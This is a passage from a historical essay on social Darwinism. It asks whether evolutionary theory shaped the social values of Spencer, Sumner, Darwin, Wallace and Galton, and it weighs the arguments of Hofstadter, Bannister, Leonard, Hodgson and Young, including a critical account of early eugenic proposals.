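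His arguments make this unlikely for the politics as a whole. Spencer came from a family of religious dissenters who had their own reasons to object to a state that supported an official church, and the letters rest mainly on natural rights. The central principle of *Social Statics* is that everyone may do as he pleases so long as he does not infringe the equal freedom of others. Spencer deduced much from it that no employer or landlord would have asked for, including the conclusion that private property in land was unjust. George admired this part of the book so much that he felt betrayed when Spencer cut it from the revised edition of 1892. Spencer had believed in evolution throughout the forty years between the editions, so evolution can hardly explain both why he attacked landed property and why he stopped.

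Belief in Lamarckian inheritance did not commit anyone to small government either. Lester Frank Ward, a sociologist who wanted the state to plan social improvement, held much the same view of heredity as Spencer. Leonard writes that when Weismann attacked Lamarckism, American reformers like Ward were in the awkward position of defending Spencer, whose economics they loathed.

Evolutionary ideas may have had a narrower effect, on how Spencer weighed suffering. The passage in which he described nature as trying to get rid of the unfit does not follow from his principle of equal freedom. A person could believe that the state has no right to tax him for poor relief and still regret that the poor go hungry. Spencer came close to not regretting it, because he believed that hardship made people exert themselves and that their children inherited the improvement. If that belief led him to accept misery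 that would otherwise have troubled him, it changed his values before Darwin had published anything on evolution.

Even after 1859, Spencer relied more on the inheritance of traits acquired through effort than on selection to explain recent human progress. In *The Principles of Biology* he credited the progress of recent centuries almost wholly to this Lamarckian adaptation. According to Bannister, he coined "survival of the fittest" to avoid the suggestion in "natural selection" that nature has no direction, and then spent years unsure whether this law still operated in civilised society.

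Weismann's attack is therefore a possible test by correction. In 1889 Weismann reported that mice whose tails he had cut off did not have short-tailed young, and many biologists took this as decisive. If Spencer was wrong about inheritance, hardship could improve the population only by killing people or keeping them childless, a much less attractive argument for free markets. Spencer wrote that sound opinions in ethics and politics depended on the answer, and in 1893 he published a long defence of his side, "The Inadequacy of Natural Selection". After fifty years of argument he had good reason to resist the correction, and because he never accepted it, nobody can say whether it would have changed his politics.

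Spencer consistently opposed war and empire. In *Social Statics* he mocked the English for justifying colonial aggression by saying that the Creator intended "the Anglo-Saxon race to people the world", and he condemned the "piratical spirit" of imperialism. Empire could be profitable for British business, and a philosopher who merely supplied whatever doctrine commerce needed would have been less critical of it. He showed the same independence toward his American admirers. When businessmen and professional men gave him a dinner in New York in 1882, he told them in his speech that Americans worked too hard.

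### Sumner's epigrams and Sumner's tariffs

Sumner gave the reformers better material for their criticism. Two or three times in the early 1880s, he said that the only alternative to the survival of the fittest was the survival of the unfittest. The line was neat in debate, but it only harmed him. The *New York Times* attacked him, and so did the *Nation*, which often took his side. He left the line out of *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other*, the book that Ward reviewed angrily in 1884.

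In his review, Ward accused Sumner of putting human activity on a level with that of animals. Bannister objected that Ward had read a Malthusian argument as a Darwinian one. Sumner used "the struggle for existence" for the effort of all people to get a living from nature, with capital as their chief weapon, and thought this struggle had become fairly easy in modern times. He called rivalry among people "the competition of life". Hofstadter suspected that Sumner kept the two apart to soothe the resentment of the poor, and added that Sumner sometimes compared human competition directly with the struggle among animals. Bannister replied that Hofstadter gave no examples, and reported finding none himself.

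He may have read Sumner too kindly. As late as 1902, Sumner called millionaires a product of natural selection, as Leonard also acknowledges. Sumner meant that society picks out the men who can manage very large enterprises, which is closer to hiring than to predation. But he was still using Darwin's mechanism to defend great wealth, twenty years after the epigrams had got him into trouble. He had learned to be careful with the vocabulary but had not given it up completely.

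Darwinism was never a large part of Sumner's work. Hodgson counts one mention of Darwin in *Folkways* (1906), Sumner's most important treatise, while Leonard counts a few. Albert Keller, Sumner's student and a keen evolutionist, regretted that his teacher had paid so little attention to extending evolution to society. Sumner had started from Malthus and the classical economists, whose ideas could support his case for free markets without Darwin.

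American manufacturers profited from tariffs that kept out foreign goods, and the Republican Party protected those tariffs. Sumner opposed both the tariffs and state aid to the poor because he thought that in each case politicians were taking money from people who had earned it and giving it to people with influence. He called the person who paid the "forgotten man", who worked, minded his own business and had nobody to lobby for him. He considered plutocracy, or rule by the rich, as great an evil as socialism, and in 1909 he accused the Republicans of acquiring "the character of a conspiracy" to hold power for plutocratic ends. He also opposed the Spanish-American War.

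Sumner opposed protective tariffs, which he would have supported if he had been finding reasons for whatever industry wanted. This evidence is imperfect, because importers gained from free trade, so opposing tariffs did not put him against business as such, and as a professor he had no factory to lose. But it is hard to see which interest would have required him to offend protected manufacturers, trade unionists and imperialists in turn. It is easier to believe that he meant what he said. Hofstadter, who had classed Sumner as a conservative, noticed the difficulty but could only joke in his 1959 introduction that no conservative had ever been so progressive.

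But Sumner's sincerity does not show that Darwin had persuaded him of anything. He held his economic views before he took up the biology, and he kept them after he grew wary of it. He passes the earlier test of cost but fails the test of timing, which fits an old conviction much better than a new one.

### How the label reached them

Neither man ever called himself a social Darwinist, and for most of their lives hardly anyone else used the term in English. Searches of JSTOR, a large database of academic journals, give some idea of how rare it was. The figures below are Leonard's, and the last column is calculated from them.

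| Period | Articles and reviews using "social Darwinism" or a close variant | Items searched | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1916 | 11 | over 203,000 | about 1 in 18,500 |
| 1916 to 1943 | 49 | over 216,000 | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 1944 to May 2007 | 4,258 | about 2,475,000 | about 1 in 580 |

The term "Social Darwinism" was rare in early academic journals, though the count depends on what a search includes. In *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, Hodgson (2004) counted nine uses up to 1914 in a collection of over 42,000 items, or about one in 4,700. When he repeated the search in 2023 with far more foreign journals, he found 126 uses up to 1939, most of them in languages other than English.

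Hodgson's searches of academic journals show that nobody at the time recognised a school of social Darwinists led by Spencer. They don't show how many people held the opinions later given that label. People could defend ruthless competition in Darwin's name without using the term "social Darwinism", which their critics chose later, and academic journals are a poor source for what was said at chambers of commerce. Hodgson accepts that individualist and racist ideas were common.

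The label "Social Darwinism" came from Europe, where the French anarchist Émile Gautier used it in 1880 against people who defended capitalist competition with Darwin. By the First World War, critics mostly used it to mean the defence of war and racial conflict. In 1906 Collin Wells presented a paper called "Social Darwinism" to the American Sociological Society. Its published version is the only article or review Hodgson found in the database that openly recommended anything under that name. Ward, who was asked to comment on the paper, was surprised to find it was about eugenics.

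The next year Ward wrote that he had never seen "any distinctively Darwinian principle" in discussions of social Darwinism, and that it was quite wrong to use the term for laissez-faire. He thought laissez-faire was false, but that its errors did not come from Darwinism. This looks like a decisive admission because Ward was Sumner's fiercest critic, and Leonard gives it considerable weight.

Ward's protest against the term "social Darwinism" is limited evidence that nobody made the Darwinian argument for competition. He had himself accused free-marketeers of "animal economics" for years. Bannister explains that Ward gained a personal reason to want the term abolished when the Russian sociologist Jacques Novicow listed him among the social Darwinists, because Ward believed that struggle between races had driven progress. Even while protesting, Ward maintained that something close to the Darwinian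 argument for competition was "practically the attitude" of most scientific men who had expressed a view. He believed that the argument was common and that it rested on a misunderstanding of Darwin.

Writers began calling Sumner and Spencer Social Darwinists in the 1930s. Leonard credits Hofstadter's 1941 article on Sumner with first applying the label to Sumner, but Hodgson found that the sociologist Bernhard Stern had done so in 1933. In 1937 the economist Leo Rogin quoted a Soviet author who connected Spencer with Social Darwinism. Meanwhile, the sociologist Talcott Parsons had extended the term to any use of Darwin's concepts in social science. Hofstadter's book then made the term famous.

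Hodgson attributes this revival to the Great Depression and sympathy for the Soviet Union. Stern joined the American Communist Party, and Hofstadter belonged to it briefly. "I hate capitalism and everything that goes with it," Hofstadter wrote to friends in 1939. Hodgson's explanation is similar to the one Hofstadter gave for the businessmen, that people took up a way of talking about Darwin because it suited what they already wanted. It also has the same weakness. Whether Hofstadter described Sumner correctly depends on what Sumner wrote, not on why Hofstadter disliked him.

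Leonard is fairer to the book than its reputation might suggest. He imagines two Hofstadters in it, one who despised free markets and used "social Darwinism" to discredit them, and another who disliked any use of biology in social thought. The second recorded that reformers, including some progressive economists, had used evolution to support eugenics, racism and empire. Hofstadter called this "Darwinian collectivism". Readers remembered the attack on free markets. About a third of the articles that have used "social Darwinism" since 1944 also mention Spencer or Sumner, whereas Leonard found only fourteen uses of "Darwinian collectivism" and its individualist counterpart, eight of them in reviews of the book. Because of this confusion, the *New York Times* had to print a correction in 2007 after saying that Spencer had used evolution to justify colonialism.

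### Did the revisionists read too finely?

Hofstadter saw an early draft of Bannister's argument and answered it in a letter of October 1968. He wrote that Bannister read his sources with "a fineness of distinction" that logic might justify, but that even people who try to be rational make cruder distinctions. This is a good objection, because a shopkeeper who had heard of Malthus, Spencer and Darwin would not have kept their ideas separate. If he came away with a general impression that science supported the strong, the effect on his poorer neighbours would have been much the same whichever of the three he had misunderstood.

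Bannister admits he has no simple answer to the larger question of how to study ideas, but he partly answers it by pointing out that people at the time drew the distinction themselves. Writers who applied "the survival of the fittest" to society often put the phrase in quotation marks, apologised for it or worried about whether it was proper, and people who shared their politics protested. The *Nation* did not dispute Sumner's economics, but it objected to the phrase. This does not show what the shopkeeper thought, since he left no record, but it does count against the idea that free-marketeers took up Darwin's language by instinct, because they seem to have noticed that it was dangerous.

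Mike Hawkins, in *Social Darwinism in European and American Thought* (1997), defends the older view on different grounds. Critics had argued that there was no such doctrine as social Darwinism because its supposed adherents disagreed about nearly everything in politics. Hawkins replies that it was a world view rather than a political doctrine. Social Darwinists believed that biological laws govern human beings along with the rest of nature, and that population pressure on resources causes a struggle for existence. They also believed that traits that help in the struggle can spread by inheritance, and that over time this process produces new species and eliminates others. Finally, they held that the same process explains many features of human culture, perhaps all of them. A pacifist and a general could both accept these beliefs and still disagree about war. Weikart welcomed the book as a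 superb corrective to Bannister.

Hodgson, who summarises Hawkins to criticise him, argues that the definition covers too many people. Hawkins includes the philosophers William James and John Dewey. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who thought that natural selection favoured cooperation, should also qualify, and Hodgson suspects that Hawkins leaves him out because Kropotkin was on the left.

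For the question of values, Hawkins's definition of Social Darwinism as a world view is more useful than Bannister's definition of it as a set of catchwords. A world view is much closer to an ontology, and somebody can absorb one without ever quoting it. But Hawkins's solution to the problem of political disagreement has a drawback. If Spencer and Hitler held the same picture of nature, as he maintains, then something outside his definition must explain why Spencer wanted the state to do almost nothing and Hitler wanted it to do almost anything.

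Bannister has two further answers to the critics who said his definition was so strict that nobody would meet it. First, finding nobody would be a discovery, since it would mean that the accusers were doing something other than describing their opponents. Second, he never needed the number to be zero. By a "myth" he means an image that exaggerates something real, so he would expect a few genuine examples. He can also show the problem with looser definitions. Greta Jones's study of English thought counts Parsons as a social Darwinist, although Parsons had spent years using the term to keep biology out of sociology.

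Young argues that Darwin's science came partly from political economy. This explains why businessmen seldom invoked Darwin, since they already had the economic arguments in a form that had not yet caused religious offence. Bannister thinks that these arguments became harder to defend once people associated them with Darwin. Young's argument therefore gives Hofstadter less support than it might seem to, even though a businessman who used Malthus was using an idea that Darwin had also used.

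American defenders of markets could be pitiless without Darwin's help. A manufacturer could turn away a striker's family with a clear conscience on the authority of Malthus or the Book of Proverbs. He would probably have done the same, for the same reasons, if the *Origin* had never appeared. Carnegie is a more doubtful case. He recalled in his autobiography that after he lost his religion, Darwin and Spencer had given him a new faith, with the motto "All is well since all grows better". He was already rich by then, and their ideas seem to have affected his peace of mind more than the way he ran his mills.

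## Darwin and Wallace on the social meaning of one theory

American businessmen could ignore natural selection because they had other arguments, but its two discoverers, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, could hardly do so. Both understood the theory as well as anyone alive, and both asked what it meant for modern society. They also came from different classes. Darwin lived largely on family money. Wallace, according to Paul, was one of very few British naturalists from outside the elite, and his family could not afford to keep him in school past fourteen. If class decided what people found in the theory, the two men should have drawn different social lessons from it.

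### The argument about the weak

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin said that he had taken most of his remarks on selection in civilised nations from Wallace, Galton and William Greg, a retired mill owner. He believed that among "savages" the weak in body or mind soon died, whereas in civilised societies asylums, poor laws and vaccination let them live to have children, and that this harmed the stock.

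Darwin then used his own theory to explain why people help the helpless. Earlier in the chapter he had argued that a tribe of brave, faithful and sympathetic people would defeat a tribe of selfish ones, so selection between tribes would spread the social instincts. He doubted that selection within a tribe could do this, since a man who died for his comrades often left no children, so there he gave more weight to habit and the love of praise. He called help for the weak "mainly an incidental result" of the sympathy that people had acquired in these ways and later extended more widely.

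Darwin thought that people could not suppress this sympathy, "even at the urging of hard reason", without damaging the noblest part of their nature. A surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he knows that he is acting for the patient's good, but deliberately neglecting the weak would mean committing "an overwhelming present evil" for a benefit that might never come. He concluded that people must bear the bad effects of the weak surviving and having children. In 1874 he kept this conclusion but dropped the words "without complaining", which had appeared in the first edition, the one Paul quotes.

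The evolutionary origin of sympathy supports this argument less than it seems to. By calling help for the weak incidental, Darwin conceded that selection had not favoured it for its own sake. Sympathy spread because it helped groups win wars, which nursing invalids does not do. Someone who valued only what selection favours could have taken this as a reason to curb the instinct. Darwin called it noble, a judgement he could not have derived from natural selection.

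Darwin weighed an evil done now against a possible later gain, rather than arguing that sympathetic nations defeat harsh ones and that harshness would therefore harm the stock more than it helped. A reader who felt surer of the gain could weigh the two differently. Such a reader would have some trouble with Darwin's comparison to a surgeon, though, because a surgeon hurts a patient for that patient's own sake, whereas neglect hurts one person for the sake of other people's descendants.

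Without a theory of selection, Darwin would have had little reason to think that a hospital could harm later generations. By 1871 he did think so, and he stayed worried. Wallace recalled that in one of their last conversations Darwin was gloomy about the future because natural selection "had no play" in modern civilisation. Yet his judgement about what people may do to the helpless stayed the same, even though his beliefs about the facts had changed a great deal. If he had cared only about heredity, those new beliefs should have changed the policy he supported, but other values mattered more to him.

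The theory may still have given Darwin a new concern, for a "race of man" that could suffer injury even while its members lived longer and more comfortably. He judged other institutions by this concern too, objecting that large standing armies kept the finest young men from marrying, exposed them to early death and left the feebler ones at home to have families. But it had little effect on his own family decisions. He worried about inbreeding and about passing on his poor health, yet he married his first cousin and had many children with her.

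Elsewhere in the *Descent* Darwin accepted suffering more easily. He accepted that Europeans would displace other peoples, as Wallace had predicted in an 1864 paper on race. Although he did not want anyone to neglect the poor deliberately, he was willing to let rapid population growth continue, knowing that it leads to infanticide in some societies and abject poverty in others. At the end of the book he wrote that the rate of increase "must not be greatly diminished by any means", because without a severe struggle people would sink into indolence. He also wrote that there should be "open competition for all men", but added at once that habit, reason, instruction and religion do far more for moral qualities than selection does.

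### Darwin's fortune and the letter to Fick

Darwin's father gave him an allowance and Down House, his home in Kent, and left him a large inheritance in 1848. When Darwin died, his estate was worth over a quarter of a million pounds, not counting a trust for his wife.

Inherited wealth is a problem for anyone who thinks the ablest should succeed. Darwin admitted that the children of the rich start ahead in the "race for success", whatever their physical or mental abilities, but he called the inheritance of property "very far from an evil". He argued that the arts could not progress without capital, and that the sons of moderately rich men still had to compete in trades and professions. Darwin, who was himself well educated and did not have to work for a living, also argued that a country needed well-instructed men "who have not to labour for their daily bread", because they did all the high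 intellectual work.

Darwin seems to be defending his own position here. He had judged poor relief by its effect on selection, but when inherited wealth did badly by that measure, he added another, the progress of the arts. He did condemn primogeniture, the custom of leaving an estate to the eldest son, because it allowed even feeble eldest sons to marry while abler younger brothers often could not. But Darwin was a younger son, and much of his income came from investments, so this criticism did not threaten his own position. Paul thinks such views clearly mark Darwin as a Whig, a supporter of the reforming party to which his family had long been loyal.

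Without his father's money, however, Darwin might never have spent twenty years on the *Origin*, so he could reasonably conclude that private fortunes sometimes pay for science. His wealth also gave him a motive for believing this, and his argument alone does not show whether his experience or his self-interest mattered more.

Darwin was blunter in private. On 26 July 1872 he wrote to Heinrich Fick, a law professor in Zurich, in what its editors call the *Letter favouring competition among trades unions and the working classes*. Fick had sent him an essay that proposed restricting marriage for men unfit for military service, to offset the loss of fit men in war, and opposed egalitarian policies because they favoured the weak. Darwin thanked him and hoped he would discuss "an allied point". British trade unions insisted that all workmen, "the good and bad, the strong and weak", should work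 the same hours for the same wages. They also opposed piece-work, and Darwin feared that cooperative societies excluded competition too. This seemed to him "a great evil for the future progress of mankind".

As far as the letter shows, Fick had not asked about trade unions. Darwin raised them himself, and his reasoning is hard to reconcile with what he had written about inherited wealth. A union that wins equal pay for quick and slow workmen weakens the link between ability and success, and so does a father who leaves a fortune to a slow son. Yet Darwin called equal pay a great evil and inherited wealth very far from one. The outlook of a man with rents and investments explains this difference more easily than concern about selection does.

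But Darwin's next sentence took back much of the complaint. Under any system, he wrote, temperate and frugal workmen would have an advantage and "leave more offspring than the drunken and reckless". If so, the unions' rules could not do much harm to heredity, and someone who only wanted an argument against the unions would hardly have added this point. When Darwin cited Fick's essay in the second edition of the *Descent*, he praised its remarks on conscription. Paul notes that Darwin never published his own remarks about the unions, partly out of caution and partly because he always had second thoughts. He had, however, already published the general principle of open competition.

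### Wallace's conclusions

Wallace thought the state should abolish the inheritance of property. By Darwin's own standard, Wallace had the better case, because Darwin had written that laws and customs should not prevent the ablest from succeeding best, and inherited fortunes can prevent this.

Wallace also rejected eugenics. The magazine *Current Opinion*, reviewing his late book *Social Environment and Moral Progress*, reported that he considered eugenic schemes, and any other direct interference with the freedom of marriage, "bungling and disastrous". He wanted radical economic reform first. He thought that once women were independent, their free choice of husbands would act as a new kind of selection. Many social radicals shared this reasoning, which Paul explains as follows. A woman without money may have to marry a stupid or vicious man because he is rich. If she can support herself,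 she can refuse him, and he is less likely to leave children.

Wallace wrote about human social evolution in his 1890 essay *Human Selection*, which he later ranked as his most important contribution to sociology. *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* (Stack, 2024) cites an interview in which Wallace argued that human intellect and morals had hardly changed since ancient Egypt. Stack aptly calls Wallace's opposition "Darwinian". Like the eugenists, Wallace thought selection was not improving modern people and wished it would, but he wanted women to do the selecting.

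| | Darwin | Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| Early circumstances | Allowance and later a large inheritance from his father | Left school at about fourteen for lack of money |
| Inherited property | Defended moderate fortunes, condemned primogeniture | Wanted to abolish inheritance |
| Source of the higher mental and moral powers | Selection, habit, praise and blame, instruction | From 1868, guidance from a spirit world |
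| Who should marry | Hoped that the weak would refrain, but did not expect it | Women should choose freely, without outside interference |
| Died | 1882 | 1913 |

Class seems a good explanation of Darwin and Wallace's disagreement about inheritance, but with only two men to compare, any other difference between them fits equally well. For example, after 1868 they no longer fully agreed on how the theory applied to human beings. Wallace traced the moral faculties to a spirit world, so he might well have expected less from attempts to breed for them. Darwin died the year before Galton coined the word "eugenics", so he never had to take a position on the organised movement, whereas Wallace lived to see its early years.

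Other influences on Wallace had little to do with his schooling. Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* came out when Wallace was fifty-six, helped inspire his social ideas. The Victorian Web's *Wallace's objections to Francis Galton* quotes the historian Martin Fichman, who thinks Wallace's empathy and appreciation of indigenous cultures separated him from Galton. Early hardship may explain some of this, since a man with a large inheritance might have read George less sympathetically. But some radicals came from privileged families. Kropotkin, the anarchist who found cooperation in nature, was born a prince, and Friedrich Engels helped run his family's cotton business while he and Marx planned the end of private capital.

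Darwin and Wallace were also closer on breeding than on money. Neither ever proposed that the state should control who had children. Paul writes that Darwin found all the concrete suggestions impractical or morally suspect, and that he was too much of a Whig even to consider having the state segregate the reckless. Darwin was rich and Wallace poor, but their views followed that difference most closely on a question about wealth itself, and they gave much the same answer on whether to coerce the weak.

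### Were the interests already in the theory?

Darwin's circumstances may have shaped the theory of natural selection itself, as well as his interpretation of it. Marx's joke about Darwin finding English society among the beasts and plants suggests this possibility. In the same letter, Marx was amused that Darwin claimed to apply Malthus to plants and animals, because Malthus's whole argument had depended on a contrast between human beings, who multiplied geometrically, and the plants and animals they ate. If Darwin had built the economics of his class into his picture of nature, it is no surprise that people of his class could draw the same economics from his theory.

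The historian of science Robert Young made the fullest case for this view. *Darwinism Is Social* compares Malthus with William Paley, a theologian who also knew that animals produce more young than can survive. Paley described the resulting deaths as "thinnings" that kept a well-designed world in balance, which suited a settled rural society where people were supposed to be content with their lot. Malthus described a constant pressure that drove naturally lazy people to exert themselves. Darwin extended this pressure to all living things. He ended the chapter on instinct in the *Origin* with a general law by which living things advanced: "multiply, vary, let the strongest live and the weakest die". Young concludes that Darwinism and Social Darwinism differ only in "level and scope", since both are social.

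His best evidence is that Darwin's warning at the end of the *Descent*, that people would sink into indolence without a severe struggle, is nearly the same as an argument Malthus made in 1798. Malthus wrote that if food had increased as fast as population, man might never have emerged from the savage state. One of the harshest social judgements in the *Descent* was therefore already forty years old when Darwin first read Malthus in 1838, and Darwin did not need his biological evidence to reach it.

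Engels had called the process a "conjuror's trick" in a November 1875 letter to the Russian sociologist Pyotr Lavrov, which Young quotes. Darwinists, he wrote, had transferred Hobbes's war of all against all, the economists' doctrine of competition and Malthus's theory of population from society to nature. They then transferred these ideas back to society and claimed to have proved them to be eternal laws.

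If Young and Engels are right, it is harder to treat Darwin's theory as an independent cause of anyone's opinions. Suppose a banker's son in 1875 believes in natural selection and wants to cut poor relief. The first belief may have led him to the second, or both may come from the political economy he learned from his father. Even if he read Darwin before he thought about the poor, that would prove little, because the theory already contained some of the same economics.

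A theory shaped by its society can still change people, however. A reader who had never heard of the English poor law could be changed by the *Origin*, whatever Darwin had been reading in 1838. In *Engels to Pyotr Lavrov*, Engels unintentionally gives an example. He mocks the German-speaking materialists Vogt, Büchner and Moleschott for stressing cooperation in nature before Darwin, such as plants giving animals oxygen and animals giving plants carbonic acid and manure, and then seeing only struggle after him. Their picture of nature had changed even though their class presumably had not. Wallace also complicates a simple class explanation, because he had no property but, like Darwin, credited Malthus with giving him the idea of natural selection.

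Moral commitments, as well as economic interests, may have shaped the theory. Adrian Desmond and James Moore argue in *Darwin's Sacred Cause* (2009) that a hatred of slavery drove Darwin's work on evolution. Petzold (2009), in *Reading “Darwin’s Sacred Cause”*, quotes their claim that a notion of "brotherhood" grounded this work from 1837. Darwin came from a family of anti-slavery campaigners, and in Brazil in 1832 he nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* by quarrelling with its captain over whether slaves could speak freely in front of their master.

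Radick (2009), in *Book of the week*, explains how these politics might have entered the science. Opponents of slavery had pictured the human races as branches of one family tree, and on Desmond and Moore's account Darwin extended that tree to all animals and plants. Louis Agassiz, a Harvard naturalist, told an audience in the slave city of Charleston in 1850 that the races were separate species. Desmond and Moore think Darwin wrote the *Origin* largely against him. Darwin soaked seeds in salt water to show that plants could cross oceans, so similar species in distant places need not have been created separately. He bred pigeons to show that very different breeds had one wild ancestor.

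Radick admires Desmond and Moore's *Darwin's Sacred Cause* but observes that, even on its own evidence, slavery hardly featured in the reflections that led Darwin to accept evolution. In his review, Waller asks why someone who mainly wanted to prove human brotherhood would bother with plants and animals when he could have defended descent from Adam and Eve. He also asks why such a man wrote so coolly about the extinction of the Australian Aborigines. Allen Esterson, whose abstract appears in the comments on Friends of Darwin's *Book review*, thinks Darwin's boyhood passion for beetles and his training in natural science are enough to explain his persistence. Given these objections, Desmond and Moore make a better case for why Darwin cared so much about common descent than for why he became an evolutionist.

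Even that smaller claim matters for the question of values, because it implies that values would have helped to shape beliefs about nature. A man who already believed in human brotherhood would have been readier to see common ancestry in nature. But he could not make his readers draw the same moral from it. Waller points out that racists could accept a common ancestor and simply place it many millions of years ago.

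Bannister makes a similar point against Young. He argues that showing Darwin's science was ideological from the start does not show that anyone then put it back to ideological use. Darwin and most of his contemporaries declined to defend exploitation, even though passages in the *Descent* may seem to lead logically to such a defence. Bannister also noticed that the most explicit use of "survival of the fittest" among Young's examples is in a 1980 *Computer Weekly* editorial about IBM's dominance.

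This is a fair criticism of Young's evidence, and the early reaction to the *Origin* partly supports it. In May 1860 Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell about "rather a good squib" in a Manchester newspaper, according to which he had proved that might is right, and therefore that Napoleon was right and so was every cheating tradesman. The ruthless reading was a joke at Darwin's expense, and he passed it on as one. But Bannister was writing in 1988, seven years before Weikart published an article on the letter to Fick. In that letter Darwin did use the theory to argue against equal wages and for piece-work, though only in private, and he qualified the argument in the next sentence.

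## Galton and the British eugenics movement

Francis Galton is the prominent Victorian most likely to have got new values from Darwin's theory. He said that the *Origin* had changed his beliefs about God, and he came to want the improvement of human stock to become something like a national religion. Darwin, his cousin, came to believe that hospitals and poor relief harmed human heredity, but still thought that people must help the weak. Galton had inherited money and had ordinary reasons to like a doctrine that ranked people by birth, but some of his later writing about sin and duty is hard to explain by his income.

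### What the *Origin* did to Galton's religion

Galton wrote to Darwin on 24 December 1869 to thank him for praising *Hereditary Genius*, Galton's new book on talented families. He recalled being "wretched" under the old arguments from design, by which people inferred a creator from the way living things fit their surroundings. He had felt they were worthless but could not prove it. He wrote that the *Origin* "formed a real crisis in my life" and drove away his superstition as if it had been a nightmare.

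Galton told much the same story forty years later, long after Darwin's death, which suggests that his earlier thanks were not just exaggerated out of reverence. In his 1909 memoir, partly reprinted as *Recollection of Darwin*, he credited *On the Origin of Species* with demolishing "a multitude of dogmatic barriers by a single stroke". He thought he had absorbed it so easily because he and Darwin had inherited the same bent of mind from their grandfather, Erasmus Darwin.

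Both accounts describe the loss of a belief that was already making him unhappy, and neither mentions a change in how he felt about the poor or the sick. A further passage, in Galton's *Memories of My Life*, is also evidence against a conversion. He wrote that the new views encouraged him to pursue inquiries "which had long interested me", about heredity and the possible improvement of the human race. Obvious cases of heredity had impressed him among the Cambridge men of his own time, and he had been a student there in the early 1840s. His curiosity therefore probably predated the new views, although an old man's memory of when it began is weak evidence, and he published nothing on the subject until 1865.

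Galton also did not simply find hereditary talent in the *Origin*. Ten years after publishing his theory, Darwin himself had still not concluded from it that genius was hereditary. In a letter to Galton written the previous day, Darwin, about fifty pages into *Hereditary Genius*, said that Galton had made "a convert of an opponent in one sense". Darwin had always maintained that men, fools excepted, differed little in intellect and mainly in zeal and hard work.

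### The relatives of eminent men

Galton's *Hereditary Talent and Character*, a two-part magazine essay from 1865, contains his first argument for breeding human beings. He used reference books compiled by others, so that he could not choose names to suit himself, and counted how many of the men in them had eminent relatives.

| List | Names | Counted as related to eminent people | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
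| "Original minds" who lived between 1453 and 1853 | 605 | 102 | 1 in 6 |
| A general biographical dictionary, letter M | 1,141 | 103 | 1 in 11 |
| Celebrities alive in the 1860s, letter A | 85 | 25 | 1 in 3½ |
| A dictionary of painters, letter A | 391 | 65 | 1 in 6 |
| A dictionary of musicians, letter S | 515 | 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Lord Chancellors since Henry VIII | 39 | 13 | 1 in 3 |
| Top classics graduates at Cambridge since 1824 | 41 | 12 | 1 in 3½ |

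Galton acknowledged the objection that an eminent man's son starts with advantages, and he conceded it for politics and the army. He therefore considered separately the 330 men in the first list who were distinguished in science and literature, where he thought the only such advantage was a good education. Of these, 51, or about one in six and a half, had distinguished relatives. For comparison, he guessed that Europe had educated a million students in four centuries and that only one in 3,000 had become eminent. He attributed the difference to inheritance.

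Most children in the country got very little education, so a good one was a large advantage to set aside. A scholar's son also had his father's library, friends and name. The comparison with a million students cannot separate these advantages from heredity. Galton also estimated that a Lord Chancellor's son who entered the law was over a thousand times more likely to become Chancellor than the son of "equally rich but otherwise undistinguished parents", but he had not counted any sons of such parents. His list of living celebrities with eminent relatives includes Prince Albert because of his brother. In *Hereditary Genius* he compared the sons of gifted men with the kinsmen whom popes adopted and promoted. This was a better comparison, but he admitted that he had not worked it out very carefully.

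Galton's choice of what to measure reflected his class. He treated the bar and the Cambridge examinations as fair contests of natural ability, though he had broken down from overwork at Cambridge and left without honours. One of his strongest Cambridge examples of inherited ability was the family of his wife, Louisa Butler. Her father had been the top mathematician of his year in 1794, and her brother was the top classicist of 1855.

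Galton was skeptical of hereditary titles. He calculated that if a fourteen-stone man was descended from one of William the Conqueror's barons, twenty-six generations back, only about a fiftieth of a grain of his weight came from the baron. He also attacked primogeniture, as Darwin did a few years later, and complained that money shielded the feeble children of the rich from natural selection. These arguments would not have helped a landowner justify his position, but they might have suited the interests of professionals such as doctors and Cambridge dons.

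The essay also rejected the more hopeful view, offered by Lamarck's theory, that parents could pass on the habits they acquired. Galton found no evidence that old soldiers' sons learned drill any faster than others, and people assured him that fishermen's sons got as seasick as anyone else's. He concluded that children hardly inherit their parents' acquired habits at all. Weismann reported his experiments on mice twenty-four years later. If Galton was right, only choosing who became parents could improve the stock.

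To illustrate the point, Galton divided the rising generation into two castes, A, "selected for natural gifts", and B, "the refuse". He supposed that they were equal in number and married only among themselves. If couples in A married earlier and raised two and two-thirds children each, against one and a third in B, which fits the rough figures he gave, the total population would stay the same in the first generation, but B would fall to a third of it. The ratio of B to A would halve with each generation, so B would be a fifth of the population after two generations and about 6 per cent after four. Galton thought that custom could bring this about if people came to frown on marriages between A and B as they already frowned on marriages between cousins. He also expected natural selection to help by "pressing heavily on the minority of weakly and incapable men".

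Galton's calculation works only if the children of group A are as gifted as their parents. By his own count, only eight in a hundred sons of distinguished men had rivalled their fathers. He blamed the mothers, whom the fathers had chosen more or less at random. He promised better results from gifted couples, but he had no figures for such couples.

Galton presented the more cheerful half of the scheme as a fantasy, set in "a Utopia -- or a Laputa, if you will", after the island of absurd scientists in *Gulliver's Travels*. Ten men of twenty-five learn that they have come top in a public examination of talent, character and vigour, and that ten young women have done equally well in theirs. If the couples agree to marry, the Queen will give away the brides in Westminster Abbey, and the state will pay each couple £5,000 and bring up their children. Paul notes that Galton did not turn this into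 specific measures. Galton hoped that mores would change once people saw how much breeding mattered.

### The person and the stock

A man who had always wanted his country to be healthy and well governed could have supported eugenics simply as a new means to that end, once he believed that talent was hereditary. Galton often sounds like such a man. In the passage from his 1883 book reprinted as *The Reason for Eugenics*, he looked for "intelligence and mercy" in evolution and found neither. He wanted people to make its future progress "less slow and painful". Someone who took his values from natural selection would have had no grounds for this complaint. Galton's memoir ends in the same spirit, with the hope of preventing the births of unfit people, many of whom would otherwise die young.

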